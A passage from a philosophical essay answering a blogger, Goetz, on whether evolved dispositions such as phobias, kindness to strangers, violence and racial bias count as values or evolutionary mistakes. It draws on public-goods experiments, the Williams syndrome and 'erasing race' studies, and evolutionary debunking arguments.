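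Accepting Clara's dislike as a real preference doesn't lead to an absurd result. It gives her a reason to keep mechanical snakes out of her garden, much as someone who hates the smell of lilies has a reason not to plant them. Her dislike doesn't justify Goetz's conclusion, "Death to the friendly snakes!", because she can avoid the snakes without destroying them, and she may care about other people who enjoy their company.

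A person with a phobia is harder to classify. She may say the rubber snake has no chance of hurting her, bet her savings on it, and still run out of the room. Her answers and bets show no false belief about the snake. Unlike Clara, she may not mind how it looks, and she may badly want to stop being afraid.

Öhman and Mineka (2001), in *Fears, Phobias, and Preparedness*, propose that people have an evolved fear system centred on a brain region called the amygdala. They argue that it responds automatically to ancient dangers and is "relatively impenetrable to cognitive control". If so, the woman's answers and bets may show what she believes but not what makes her run. One could describe the fear system as having its own inflated estimate of the danger, like Beth, or as giving enormous weight to the harm of missing a snake, like Anna. Her answers and bets cannot settle which description is better.

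A milder version of this conflict is common. Haselton and Nettle describe an experiment in which people watched a researcher fill two containers from the same box of sugar, but preferred the one labelled "table sugar" to the one labelled "NOT sodium cyanide". In *Alief and Belief* (2008), the philosopher Tamar Gendler calls the state behind such reactions an "alief", an automatic response that can persist when a person believes the opposite. The term usefully separates the reaction from a considered belief, but leaves open whether the reaction expresses something the person values.

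In treatment, phobias often improve when people spend time near the thing they fear and nothing bad happens, even if reassurance has never helped. The fear can therefore respond to experience, as a belief would. But people can also get used to a smell they dislike, so the improvement does not prove that a hidden belief has changed.

The woman's flight is also reasonable in one respect, because fear is unpleasant and leaving the room ends it. The preference that explains her running may therefore be a preference for not feeling terrified, which she could satisfy equally well by losing her fear. If she would gladly stay in the room once the terror had gone, her running is poor evidence that she values avoiding snakes.

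## Kindness to strangers

Few people want to be rid of their kindness the way someone with a phobia may badly want to be rid of her fear. But Goetz describes a hypothetical case in which kindness no longer serves the function it was selected for. He supposes that people with a long history of strict monogamy and nuclear families have become more altruistic than others. Members of both groups then move to a new place that has neither monogamy nor nuclear families, and the more altruistic people go on being kind to strangers. Goetz expects us to say that the two groups have different values. He thinks we would be less inclined to say that both groups want to "help their genes" and that an evolved bias leads one of them to be nice to strangers by mistake.

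### Hamilton's rule and monogamy

An altruistic act, in the biologist's sense, costs the actor offspring and brings someone else more of them. In 1964 William Hamilton proposed a rule for when selection favours such acts:

$$rb > c$$

Here $c$ is the number of offspring the helper gives up, $b$ is the number of extra offspring the recipient gains, and $r$ is their relatedness, which is roughly the chance that a given gene in the helper is also in the recipient because both inherited it from a recent ancestor. It is 0.5 for a child or a full sibling, 0.25 for a half-sibling and 0.125 for a first cousin. Why Evolution Is True's *How does altruism evolve?* repeats a remark attributed to the biologist J. B. S. Haldane, that he would lay down his life for two brothers or eight cousins. Either rescue would exactly make up for his death, since $2 \times 0.5$ and $8 \times 0.125$ both equal 1.

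Suppose a man gives away food that would have let him raise one more child, and his brother raises three more children because of it. If they are full brothers, $rb$ is $0.5 \times 3 = 1.5$, which is more than 1, so selection favours the gift. If they are half-brothers, $rb$ is 0.75, so selection disfavours it. Monogamy matters because it makes all of a couple's children full siblings. If mothers have children by two men in equal shares, siblings are related by 0.375 on average, so $rb$ averages 1.125 and selection only just favours the same gift.

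Monogamy matters even more to an animal that could stay at home and help its mother breed. If its parents mate only with each other, a new sibling is as closely related to it as its own offspring would be, so it gains genetically by staying if it can raise even slightly more siblings than offspring. If the new siblings have a different father from its own, it has to raise more than two of them for each offspring it gives up.

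Goetz cites *Altruism, Spite, and Greenbeards* (West and Gardner, 2010) for the effect of monogamy. West and Gardner discuss organisms from bacteria to humans, but their argument about monogamy concerns the extreme altruism of sterile workers in animal societies. In *Spite is the flipside of brotherly love*, Rees (2010) made fun of a blogger who had read this argument as a warning about human adultery, pointing out that West and Gardner illustrate it with termites and shrimps. The kinder human population is Goetz's own hypothetical, as his word "suppose" shows, and he offers no evidence that one exists.

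His conclusion is also hard to derive from the biology. Relatedness to a stranger is close to zero whether or not one's parents were faithful, so under Hamilton's rule selection would not favour costly gifts to strangers. Monogamy could produce kindness to strangers only if people inherited a cruder disposition than helping siblings, such as helping whoever lives nearby. That is possible, which is enough for the thought experiment. But if two real populations differed in kindness, their upbringing would be a more obvious explanation than whether their ancestors were monogamous.

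### Are generous people making an evolutionary mistake?

Scientists disagree about a real case with the same structure. In laboratory experiments, people often give money to anonymous strangers whom they will never knowingly meet again. Much of the evidence comes from the public goods game. In a common version, four players receive 20 units of money each, and each decides how much to put into a shared pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally. A player who contributes $g_i$ ends up with

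$$20 - g_i + 0.4\,(g_1+g_2+g_3+g_4)$$

Each unit she contributes returns 0.4 to every player, including her, so she loses 0.6 whatever the others do. If everyone contributes everything, each player leaves with 32 units instead of 20. But a player who keeps everything while the other three contribute everything leaves with 44. Someone who cared only about her own earnings would therefore contribute nothing, yet most players contribute something.

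One explanation is that our ancestors lived in small groups, where they usually met the same people again and heard who was generous. Kindness tended to bring something in return, so selection favoured it. On this account, the generosity people still show in laboratories, where they can get nothing in return, is an evolutionary mistake.

In *Is Strong Reciprocity a Maladaptation?* (2003), Ernst Fehr and Joseph Henrich argue that strong reciprocity was adaptive. Strong reciprocity is people's willingness to repay kindness and punish unfairness even when this leaves them worse off, including among strangers who will not meet again. Fehr and Henrich point to experiments in which people behave differently when they will deal with the same partner again or can earn a reputation, so people do not simply confuse brief encounters with lasting relationships. They also argue that our ancestors did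 meet strangers, and that anyone who treated a passing stranger like a lifelong neighbour could have come to serious harm. Selection should therefore have made people good at telling the two situations apart. Fehr and Henrich conclude that theories based on kinship and repeated dealings can't explain strong reciprocity.

Their evidence rules out the crudest version of the mistake account, in which people cannot tell a stranger from a neighbour, but not a milder one. Someone who gives eight units to a neighbour and four to a stranger can tell them apart, but the four units may still come from a disposition that evolved because most of the people our ancestors met were neighbours.

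### When the last meeting might not be the last

Delton, Krasnow and colleagues developed a milder version in *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity in one-shot encounters* (2011). They started from the fact that people who meet for the first time can't be sure they won't meet again.

A simplified example with invented figures shows why this matters. Suppose helping costs 1 and gives the partner 3. The partner plays tit for tat, which means helping at first and then copying whatever the other person did last. If the relationship lasts five rounds, someone who always helps gains 2 each time, or 10 in total. Someone who never helps gains 3 in the first round and nothing afterwards. Helping is therefore worth 7 more in a lasting relationship, but it is worth 1 less if the two never meet again. If $q$ is the probability that they never will, helping pays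 on average when

$$7(1-q) > q$$

which means whenever $q$ is below 87.5 per cent. Someone who is 80 per cent sure that she will never see her partner again should still help. The reasoning is the same as for fleeing from a stick that might be a snake, since one error costs much more than the other.

Delton and colleagues simulated populations in which agents inherited how they responded to uncertainty about whether they would meet a partner again. In some simulations, agents inherited a threshold for how much evidence they needed before treating an encounter as the only one. Selection raised the threshold until they treated most encounters as the start of a relationship. In others, agents calculated the probabilities correctly and inherited a chance of cooperating when they believed an encounter was probably the only one. When the gains from cooperation were modest, selection raised that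 chance to between 70 and 90 per cent, even if half or more of all encounters were one-off.

Zimmermann and Efferson criticised this explanation in *One-shot reciprocity under error management is unbiased and fragile* (2017). They call it unbiased because the agents behave as a rational agent with accurate beliefs would. The woman in the example estimates her chances correctly and chooses the option with the best average outcome, so she resembles Anna in the long grass, not Beth. They call it fragile because it depends on restricting what agents can do. Matthew Zefferman had shown in 2014 that generosity in single encounters does not reliably evolve if agents can use reciprocal strategies other than tit for tat. Zimmermann and Efferson found the same when agents can change their behaviour once they learn how long the relationship will last.

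The uncertainty argument also weakens as people become more certain. In the example, someone who is 99 per cent sure that she will never meet her partner again should not help. Players in an anonymous experiment have reason to be at least that sure, and most of those who cooperate say they believe the experimenter. Delton and colleagues' account can explain their gifts only if the disposition to help does not respond fully to such certainty, perhaps because our ancestors were never so certain. If so, the disposition benefited our ancestors on average, even though a gift in a laboratory brings the giver nothing.

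### Players who cooperate with computers

These accounts all depend on players understanding the game. Maxwell Burton-Chellew and Stuart West questioned this in *Prosocial preferences do not explain human cooperation in public-goods games* (2013). Their 236 participants played the ordinary game for 20 rounds and also played a disguised version, in which they put money into a "black box" that returned some amount. They did not know that other people's payments affected this amount or that their own payments benefited anyone. They contributed similar amounts in both versions. When the researchers told players more about how contributions benefited others, they contributed less.

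*Confusion and Learning in the Voluntary Contributions Game* (2012) had also withheld information from players but reached a different conclusion. It found that simple learning could not produce the pattern of contributions usually attributed to people who cooperate when others do, and concluded that cooperation and its decline over repeated rounds are not purely the result of confusion.

Games with computers are a more direct test, because giving a computer money doesn't help it. Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016), in *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*, told players that their three groupmates were computers. The players stated how much they would contribute for each average contribution the computers might make. According to ZME Science, 36 of the 72 players were conditional cooperators, who gave more when the computers gave more, and 15 were free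 riders, who gave nothing. Earlier studies found similar proportions when people played with other people. Players who misunderstood how to maximise their income tended to cooperate more.

*The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference* (2022) describes a much larger experiment at the University of Lausanne. Each of 845 participants played once with people and once with computers. Before the computer game, they had to click to confirm they understood that they were in a group with only the computer. The results were very similar in the two games.

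| | With people | With computers |
|---|---|---|
| Average contribution (share of the 20 units) | 34% | 30% |
| Conditional cooperators | 76% | 69% |
| Free riders | 10% | 17% |

A person who cooperates out of fairness should match other people's contributions but give computers nothing. Only 7 per cent of participants did this, while 65 per cent cooperated conditionally with both people and computers. In one version with computers, the boxes on the screen already contained zeros, so participants could keep all their money by leaving them unchanged, but 70 per cent changed at least some of them to give the computers money.

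Many players in public-goods games seem to believe, wrongly, that the most profitable contribution depends on what their groupmates contribute. Contributions usually fall when people play repeatedly, and some researchers attribute this to generous players who stop giving because others are selfish. Burton-Chellew and Guérin tested this explanation in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* (2022). Their experiment, with 616 participants, separated information about what other players did from information about players' own earnings. The decline came mainly from people learning from their earnings.

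Alternatively, cooperation may be so automatic that people extend it to computers. The Lausanne researchers accept that this is possible, but reply that nobody can then assume that gifts to people in the same laboratory express a considered preference, since those gifts could be automatic too. This is a fair warning, but a man who absent-mindedly thanks a cash machine may still mean it when he thanks a friend. Automatic cooperation with computers is a reason to look for better evidence about why people give to each other, but it doesn't prove that they have no considered preference for doing so.

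### Replies to the confusion hypothesis

If confusion explains why people contribute, explaining the game to them should stop them contributing. Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher (2023), in *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, tested this with 93 students in Munich, playing in groups of three. They told about half that contributing zero would earn them the most whatever the others did, explained why, and warned that anyone who contributed more than the others would end up with less than them. These students still contributed 8.0 of their 20 units on average, compared with 9.2 among students given only the standard instructions. Two-thirds of the students given the explanation were conditional cooperators, compared with 60 per cent of the others.

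The difference in contributions was not statistically significant, but the study was too small to rule out a substantial effect. Granulo and colleagues calculate that they could have reliably detected only a drop of about 3.8 units or more. The extra explanation also did not significantly improve the students' answers to test questions about the game, so some may not have taken it in. Still, it is hard to attribute all of the remaining 8 units to people who thought they were making money.

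In *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) gave players more training and required them to answer a set of questions correctly before they began. By the researchers' own measure, at most 4 per cent then misunderstood the game. Players contributed significantly more to groups of people than to groups of computers, and the proportions of free riders and conditional cooperators differed too. Wang and colleagues conclude that social preferences are crucial when people play with people. They suggest that players who still gave money to computers were mainly following social norms.

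Two groups of critics replied in the same year. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, object to how Wang and colleagues measured understanding. Wang and colleagues had asked how much a player should contribute to maximise her own benefit when the others have contributed 30 units. Burton-Chellew's group had instead asked whether the most profitable contribution depends on what the others contribute. The correct answers are "nothing" and "no", and anyone who fully understands the game should get both right. But in Wang and colleagues' second experiment, 74 per cent got the question from Burton-Chellew's group wrong, even after the training. Strømland and colleagues suggest that some players think their contribution can influence what others give in the same round.

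Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, add that the experiment had no comparison group with ordinary instructions, so it can't show that the training reduced confusion. They also note that players still gave substantial amounts to computers. In *Reply to Strømland et al.*, Wang and colleagues maintain that researchers should minimise confusion rather than use it to explain cooperation.

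Asking players whether they understood the game may not help much, because people who misunderstand a game often don't know it. In *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation*, only 2.8 per cent reported that they had not fully understood their task, and leaving them out did not change the results. The study's main finding was that people playing once did not contribute more when each unit contributed brought greater benefits. This is puzzling on either view, since greater benefits should appeal both to a generous player and to one who weighs the cost of giving. The players may have been following a norm about how much is decent to give.

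Many players probably misunderstand the game, and many probably also care, at least a little, about other people or about behaving decently. Wang and colleagues' training did not remove every misunderstanding, but misunderstanding alone does not easily explain why their players gave more to people than to computers. We therefore can't tell from the experiments how much of a typical contribution comes from kindness. Much better evidence of kindness exists outside the laboratory. For example, confusion about how to maximise income doesn't explain why someone jumps into a river to save a stranger's child.

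### Two ways of being mistaken

Suppose that Tom and Ruth, like Anna and Beth, behave alike for different reasons. Each contributes ten units in the four-player game. Tom contributes because he thinks this will make him richer. Ruth knows that she will lose six units and that the other three players will gain four each, and she thinks their gain is worth the loss to her.

Tom has made a mistake by his own standard. He wanted money and chose a way of losing it, so he will probably stop once somebody explains the rules. Ruth already knows the rules, and learning that generosity spread because her ancestors kept meeting the same people gives her no reason to keep the money, just as learning why sexual desire evolved gives the woman on the pill no reason to stop taking it. Ruth's gift is a mistake only by the standard of evolved function, which she wasn't trying to meet.

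People who give to computers out of habit are harder to classify. Suppose Sam understands the rules and knows his groupmates are computers, but gives them eight units because sharing feels like the right thing to do in a group. If he shares because he wants others to benefit, he has failed to get what he wanted, and he may find the gift silly when he notices. But he may simply like to follow the norm whoever his groupmates are, in which case he has got what he wanted. We would have to ask him which motive he had, and he might not be sure.

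This distinction also limits what Fehr and Henrich's dispute with their opponents can settle. Ruth has the same motive, and the same knowledge of what her gift will cost, whether generosity to strangers was adaptive in its own right, as Fehr and Henrich believe, or is a by-product of dealings between neighbours. The history of the motive might affect whether she should trust it, but it can't show that she misunderstood the game.

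Richard Dawkins takes a similar view in *The God Delusion* (2006). He suggests that our ancestors lived in small bands, where most people around them were relatives or likely to return help. Selection could therefore favour a simple urge to be kind, and the urge persists in cities full of strangers. Dawkins calls its effects "misfirings, Darwinian mistakes: blessed, precious mistakes". He compares the urge to sexual desire, which is no weaker in a couple who know that the pill prevents conception.

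Dawkins also compares kindness to strangers to a reed warbler wearing itself out to feed a cuckoo chick. This comparison is less apt than the one with the couple, because the warbler probably can't tell that the chick is not its own, whereas people who help a stranger usually know that he is not their brother. Dawkins can consistently call kindness both a mistake and precious, because he is judging it first by what selection kept it for and then by what he cares about.

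### Why the case is loaded

Later in his post, Goetz admits that he "cheated" with the monogamy example. He says everyone claims to favour more altruism, just as everyone would like lower taxes, so his readers do not call the kinder people mistaken. But in his example, the other group really is less altruistic. Its members would presumably be comfortable with that, and might see the kinder people's behaviour as a bias.

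We can grant this and still say that the two groups have different values. If the kinder people understand what they give up and approve of giving it, they are not mistaken by their own standards, and neither are the others when they give less. Each group may criticise the other, but calling the other biased would only express that criticism, unless somebody could point to a false belief or a goal the other had failed to reach.

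Goetz's admission weakens his argument from this example. He offers kindness to strangers, along with contraception, as evidence that people side with organismal preferences over evolutionary ones. But people who already approve of kindness would not call it an error, whatever they thought about organismal preferences in general. They might answer differently about an inherited disposition they dislike.

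## Violence and prejudice

Goetz gives two examples of inherited dispositions that most of his readers would disown. The first is violence. He says that men naturally enjoy clubbing strangers and need a great deal of social conditioning before they stop. He asks what principle lets us dismiss this enjoyment as an obsolete heuristic for protecting the tribe, but say that a couple having sex with a condom are enjoying a preference. The second is racism, which he takes to be an evolved preference because of a study of children with a rare genetic condition. Both examples depend on factual claims that researchers have investigated.

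### Do people enjoy hurting others?

Some animals seem to find fighting rewarding. Sam Golden and colleagues (2016) let male mice meet a weaker intruder in one of two chambers. About 70 per cent of the males attacked, and these mice later preferred that chamber even when it was empty. The males that had not attacked tended to avoid it.

In people, much of the evidence concerns retaliation. Brad Bushman, Roy Baumeister and Colleen Phillips (2001) found that people who expected to feel better after venting their anger responded more aggressively to an insult. The effect disappeared when the researchers gave them a pill and said it would stop their mood from changing. Many people therefore seem to retaliate because they expect to enjoy it, but they may be wrong. Kevin Carlsmith, Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert (2008) had people play a money game with a selfish partner. Those who could punish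 the partner felt worse afterwards than those who could not, although people who only imagined the situation predicted the opposite. Some people may therefore pursue revenge even though they barely enjoy it.

Unprovoked cruelty appeals to fewer people. Erin Buckels, Daniel Jones and Delroy Paulhus (2013) offered students a choice of unpleasant tasks, including cleaning toilets and dropping live insects into a grinder. About a quarter chose to kill the insects, not knowing that the grinder was rigged to leave them unharmed. In a second experiment, students who scored high on a sadism questionnaire were willing to do a boring task for the chance to blast an innocent opponent with noise. David Chester and colleagues (2019) found that more sadistic people felt more pleasure while hurting someone, but also felt worse afterwards.

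Many people find even pretend violence upsetting. Fiery Cushman and colleagues (2012) asked volunteers to hit a fake leg with a hammer and smash a doll's head against a table. The volunteers knew nobody would get hurt, but their blood vessels constricted more than when they performed similar nonviolent actions or watched someone else do the pretend violence. This constriction is a sign of stress. The sociologist Randall Collins, in *Violence* (2008), studied recordings and accounts of real confrontations and found that most people in them were tense and afraid, and that many confrontations never went beyond bluster.

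Goetz is right that men are more violent. Men make up about 90 per cent of homicide suspects worldwide, according to the United Nations, but that doesn't show that a typical man would enjoy hitting a stranger. Richard Tremblay's long-term studies give some support to Goetz's remark about conditioning. They found that children hit and kick most often at about two to four years old, and usually do so less as they grow up. Goetz's account of what violence was for is only one possibility. Martin Daly and Margo Wilson argued in *Homicide* (1988) that much killing by young men reflects competition for status and mates, which can set members of the same tribe against each other.

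### Why the victim matters

Some men do enjoy fighting, so Goetz's question still needs an answer. He assumes that anyone who condemns their violence must show that their enjoyment is not a real preference. But a man has a preference for fighting, by any reasonable test, if he goes out on Saturdays looking for a fight, tries the next town when the local pubs are quiet, and comes home happy. If he approves of that preference after careful thought, it may well be one of his values. He should still stop because, unlike the couple with the condom, he breaks the jaws of people who never agreed to fight him.

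The moral question is therefore whether he should act on the preference, not whether he has it. The answer doesn't depend on whether he wants to be rid of the desire, as a smoker may want to be rid of a craving, or on whether the heuristic is obsolete. If a tribe raided its neighbours and raised more children on the stolen food, its members' taste for violence would serve an evolved function, but the raid would still be wrong.

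Some violent preferences can be satisfied without a victim. A man who likes the contest can take up boxing, much as someone who likes sweetness can drink diet cola. Others can't, because the person wants someone to suffer. Chester and colleagues found that sadistic people's pleasure depended on the belief that their target was in pain. This preference is worse than the boxer's, but it is still a real preference.

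### Children with Williams syndrome

Goetz's claim about racism relies on a 2010 study of Williams syndrome by Andreia Santos, Andreas Meyer-Lindenberg and Christine Deruelle. People with the syndrome are missing about 26 genes and are unusually friendly to strangers. National Geographic's *Williams syndrome children show no racial stereotypes or social fear* reports that the researchers compared 20 white children with the syndrome, aged 7 to 16, with 20 other white children of similar mental age. Each child heard short stories containing flattering or unflattering adjectives and chose which person in a picture each story was about.

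The comparison children favoured light-skinned people in 83 per cent of their answers. Children with Williams syndrome did so in 64 per cent, which was not significantly different from the 50 per cent expected by chance. Both groups gave gender stereotypes in more than 90 per cent of their answers, according to The Transmitter's *Williams syndrome precludes racial bias, study finds*. Goetz inferred that racism, and perhaps sexism, are "evolved preferences actively implemented by gene networks".

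Meyer-Lindenberg, the lead researcher, rejected a similar inference. He told The Transmitter that a genetic disease that left someone without hands would stop them from playing the piano, but would not make piano playing genetic. The missing genes may make children less afraid of strangers, and less fearful children may pick up fewer racial stereotypes from the people around them. He also suggested, in Live Science's *Individuals with Rare Disorder Have No Racial Biases*, that a culture that reduced social fear could reduce racial stereotypes.

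Even the link with fear is uncertain. The psychologist David Amodio pointed out to The Transmitter that many different processes could produce the same answers. Children with Williams syndrome also perceive images differently and may have trouble with some kinds of social learning. Causation could also run the other way, since children who lack stereotypes might mix more freely with everyone.

The result also doesn't show that the children had no racial bias. Their answers were 14 percentage points above chance, compared with 33 for the other group, and the smaller figure might have been statistically significant in a larger study. The sociologist Aliya Saperstein said in National Geographic that the test may partly measure what children know about their society's stereotypes. The test also didn't allow children to answer that a story fitted both people equally well.

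Later recordings of electrical activity in the brain give another reason for caution. White participants with Williams syndrome, like those without it, responded differently to black and white faces within the first 200 milliseconds. This is evidence against the idea that people with the syndrome do not notice race. However, the recordings did not repeat the picture test, and someone can notice race without holding a stereotype about it.

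The original study tested only white children, so it could not distinguish a preference for one's own race from a preference for the higher-status race. Kenneth and Mamie Clark's earlier doll study, published in 1947, suggests that status matters. About two-thirds of the black American children they tested preferred to play with a white doll. An inborn preference for one's own race would not explain that choice, but growing up in a society that favoured white people could.

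### Sorting people by race

Kurzban, Tooby and Cosmides (2001) also give a general reason to doubt that selection gave people a disposition specifically about race. In *Can race be erased?*, they argue that our ancestors travelled on foot and rarely moved home by more than 40 miles, so they would almost never have met anyone from a population distant enough to count as another race. But our ancestors would have needed to know who was on whose side. The researchers propose that people evolved to track alliances, using whatever noticeable features go with them, such as dress or accent. In a segregated society, skin colour becomes one of those features.

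They tested this with a memory task. Students saw photographs of eight young men from two basketball teams that had been in a fight, along with 24 remarks from an argument between them. Each team had two black and two white players. After a one-minute distraction, the students unexpectedly had to say who had made each remark. Their mistakes showed how they had sorted the men, because someone who remembers only that a black player made a remark will tend to confuse him with another black player.

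Each question had seven wrong answers. One was a player of the same race and team as the speaker, and each of the other three combinations of race and team included two players. The researchers therefore halved the error counts for those three combinations, so that random guessing would give a score of about zero for sorting by either race or team. They reported the strength of sorting as an effect size from 0 (no sorting) to 1 (the maximum).

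The students saw the players for less than four minutes. When all the players wore the same colour, the effect for sorting by race was 0.67 and the effect for sorting by team was 0.31. When each team had its own colour, the effect for race fell to 0.49 and the effect for team rose to 0.79. In a repeat with new photographs, the effect for race fell from 0.57 to 0.15, which was no longer statistically significant. In a version with men and women, the effect for sorting by sex fell only from 0.91 to 0.84.

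Others found a smaller change. Voorspoels, Bartlema and Vanpaemel (2014), in *Can race really be erased?*, repeated the experiment online with 463 Americans. Adding team colours reduced the average score for sorting by race from 1.77 to 1.24, or about 30 per cent. Woodley of Menie, Heeney and colleagues (2020), in *A Meta-Analysis of the “Erasing Race” Effect in the United States*, combined nine results from five studies, including these, and also found a small but fairly consistent reduction, so "erased" overstates the usual result.

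The original design also had a flaw that researchers overlooked for nearly 20 years. Pietraszewski (2021), in *The correct way to test the hypothesis*, points out that both teams were racially mixed whether or not they wore different colours. The experiment therefore tested the effect of adding colours, not the effect of learning that race did not predict who was on whose side. He adds that the method of correcting for chance was biased.

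Pietraszewski ran a new experiment with 396 students and a better correction. In the comparison condition, the people in the photographs wore the same two colours and made hostile remarks, but nothing suggested that they belonged to teams. Students in this condition ignored the colours and sorted the people strongly by race and sex. Other students saw the same people presented as members of two mixed teams.

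| What students saw | Sorting by race | Sorting by sex |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile remarks, no teams | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Two football teams | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Two basketball teams | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| Two basketball teams, with colours still visible during the memory test | −0.07 | 0.62 |

The last row has the most dramatic result but is the least trustworthy, because students could use the visible colours to match remarks to teams without remembering the speaker. Pietraszewski included this condition partly to measure that problem. The two middle rows, which are better evidence, show that sorting by race fell considerably when race stopped predicting alliances, while sorting by sex fell less or not at all.

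This effect doesn't require rivalry. Pietraszewski, Cosmides and Tooby (2014), in *The Content of Our Cooperation, Not the Color of Our Skin*, found that peaceful cooperation could also reduce sorting by race, even without team colours. Pietraszewski (2015), in *Constituents of political cognition*, found a similar result when support for political parties cut across race. In a further experiment, the relevant category was not an alliance, and people still sorted by race as much as before. This makes it less likely that race is simply easy to displace.

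Some critics dispute the evolutionary part of the argument. Woodley of Menie and colleagues describe a rival view that very different peoples met and fought often enough during human history for selection to favour attention to ancestry. But even if such meetings were common, defenders of this view would have to explain why a few remarks about a basketball fight weaken sorting by race much more than sorting by sex, as the alliance account predicts.

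### A preference about race or a mistake about alliances

The experiments measured memory errors, not dislike, and they did not test whether the change lasted. Kurzban and colleagues go well beyond their results when they suggest that racism itself may be easy to eradicate. But their account shows how two people could behave in the same racist way for different reasons.

Imagine two white shopkeepers who are cold towards black customers. One dislikes black people as such. The other grew up in a town where black and white people lived apart and often quarrelled, and he treats skin colour as a sign of who will take his side. Then each has a dispute with the council, and a black neighbour supports him. The second warms to his neighbour because he realises he misjudged whose side the neighbour was on. The first may be grateful but would still rather not have his neighbour in the shop.

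The second man has made a mistake by his own standard, because he wanted to know who his allies were and relied on a misleading cue. The first man has a preference about race, but it need not have evolved, since he may have learned it from his parents. Goetz's phrase "evolved preference" combines the claim that racism is a preference with the claim that it evolved. Racism could be a preference that was never selected for, or it could be an effect of an evolved disposition without being a preference about race.

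Neither explanation excuses the way the shopkeepers treat their customers. The second man's rule also leaves in place a more basic disposition to favour one's own side. People do this even when an experimenter assigns them to groups at random, as Kurzban and colleagues note. This favouritism is a better candidate than racism for an evolved preference. People don't always want to disown it, and they tend to call it loyalty when they approve.

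### Does an evolutionary origin discredit a value?

If selection left people with a tendency to favour their own side, someone might argue that its origin is a reason to distrust it. Peter Singer argues this way about a different tendency in *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005). Suppose a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. Most people think it is right to divert it onto a side track where it will kill one person, but wrong to push a large man off a footbridge to stop it. Joshua Greene and colleagues had found that cases like the footbridge produced more activity in brain areas linked with emotion. Singer argues that our ancestors could harm each other only at close quarters, so people evolved a strong reaction against pushing someone but not against throwing a switch. He thinks the difference between the two actions has no moral importance, so we should disregard the reaction and rely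 on the judgement that five deaths are worse than one.

Greene applies similar reasoning to punishment in *The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul* (2008). People want wrongdoers to suffer even when it will do no good. Greene thinks this desire is an emotional reaction that evolved because punishment had useful effects, and that philosophers who say wrongdoers deserve to suffer are inventing reasons for what they already feel.

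Both arguments are meant to discredit some moral judgements and spare others. Selim Berker objected in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (2009) that the important step is moral rather than scientific. The argument against the footbridge judgement needs the premise that killing at close quarters is morally no different from killing at a distance. Someone who accepts that premise already has a reason to reject the judgement, whatever its evolutionary history.

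Sharon Street argues in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) that the reasoning can't stop where Singer wants it to. Selection has influenced all our basic values, including our concern for our children and our belief that pain is bad. Her target is realism, the view that some things are good or bad independently of what anyone values. A realist has to say how selection is related to these independent truths, and Street thinks both possible answers are bad:

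- If there is no relation, it would be a remarkable coincidence if selection had led us to the truth. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides decide the course.
- If selection favoured ancestors who recognised moral truths, that is a scientific claim, and it has a better rival. Parents who cared for their children left more descendants whether or not there was any independent truth that they should.

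Street concludes that realism is false and that what is valuable depends on what creatures value, not that nothing matters. On her view, therefore, selection can shape a value without discrediting it.

Guy Kahane set out the structure of such arguments in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (2011). The causal premise is that evolution explains why we hold some moral belief, and the epistemic premise is that evolution does not track moral truth. The conclusion is that the belief is unjustified. Kahane points out that this works only if there is an objective truth for the belief to track. If moral truths depend on our attitudes, as Street thinks, a process that shaped our attitudes can't have led us away from the truth in the same way. And if there is an objective truth, the argument threatens every value that selection shaped, probably including Singer's concern about suffering.

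Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer replied in *The Objectivity of Ethics and the Unity of Practical Reason* (2012) that impartial concern for everyone is an exception, because selection would hardly favour caring as much about strangers as about one's family. That helps explain why impartiality might have come from reasoning. But impartiality alone doesn't determine what to want for other people, and the belief that their pain is bad has an obvious evolutionary explanation.

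Katia Vavova offers a more general reply in *The limits of rational belief revision* (2021). To show that evolution has probably made our moral beliefs mistaken, a debunker has to compare them with some idea of what is right. If we set aside all our moral beliefs, we have nothing to compare them with and so no evidence that they are mistaken. If we keep some, we may find evidence of error, but we can also use the ones we kept to correct it. Neither case justifies general doubt about morality. A realist can still find it unsettling that we have no independent check on all our values at once, but we also lack such a check on many of our most basic beliefs.

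Vavova's reply fits the case of prejudice well. A person who learns that people evolved to favour those who look like allies has a reason to check whether she treats strangers unfairly. She can use this history to find a possible mistake, but she judges it to be a mistake because she already believes that strangers' looks don't affect what she owes them.

A debunking argument also applies to beliefs, not pleasures. The man who enjoys his Saturday fights may believe that his victims deserve it, and that belief could be unjustified. But his enjoyment can't be true or false, so even a completely successful debunking argument would only remove an excuse for acting on his preference and leave the preference itself unchanged.

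### Is the condemnation of violence recent?

Goetz also questions the standpoint from which people condemn violence. He says most cultures in history would not have agreed that violence is bad, and that growing tolerance is the most noticeable change in human values. He concludes that non-violence is the least constant of our values, although we treat it as a foundation.

Goetz is right that many societies have admired warriors, kept slaves and enjoyed public executions, and that people living in them often saw nothing wrong with this. But the condemnation of violence is much older than Goetz suggests. In the fifth century BC the Chinese philosopher Mozi asked why people who condemned a single murder praised rulers for attacking other states. In the third century BC the Indian emperor Ashoka had inscriptions carved expressing remorse for the people killed in his conquest of Kalinga. Rome's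 earliest law code, the Twelve Tables, made people pay for breaking someone's bones, which counts against Goetz's claim that people in pre-Christian Europe criticised the man who failed to prevent a blow rather than the man who struck it.

His particular examples are also mixed:

- **Homer.** The *Iliad* does celebrate skill in killing, and Hector does pray that his son will bring home bloody spoils. But Zeus tells Ares, the god of war, that he is the most hateful of the gods because he loves fighting. In the *Odyssey*, harming a stranger who has come as a guest is a terrible crime. Homer's heroes did not think that all violence was good.
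- **The American Civil War and the First World War.** Goetz suggests that these wars were partly "for fun". Some young men were certainly eager to fight. But historians do not struggle to find a cause of the Civil War as much as he implies, since several seceding states said that they were defending slavery. In the last week of July 1914, hundreds of thousands of Germans attended demonstrations against war.
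- **The removal of Native Americans.** Goetz says most Americans condoned taking their land. The Indian Removal Act of 1830 passed the House of Representatives by only 102 votes to 97, and Native Americans, who had no vote on it, had their own opinion.
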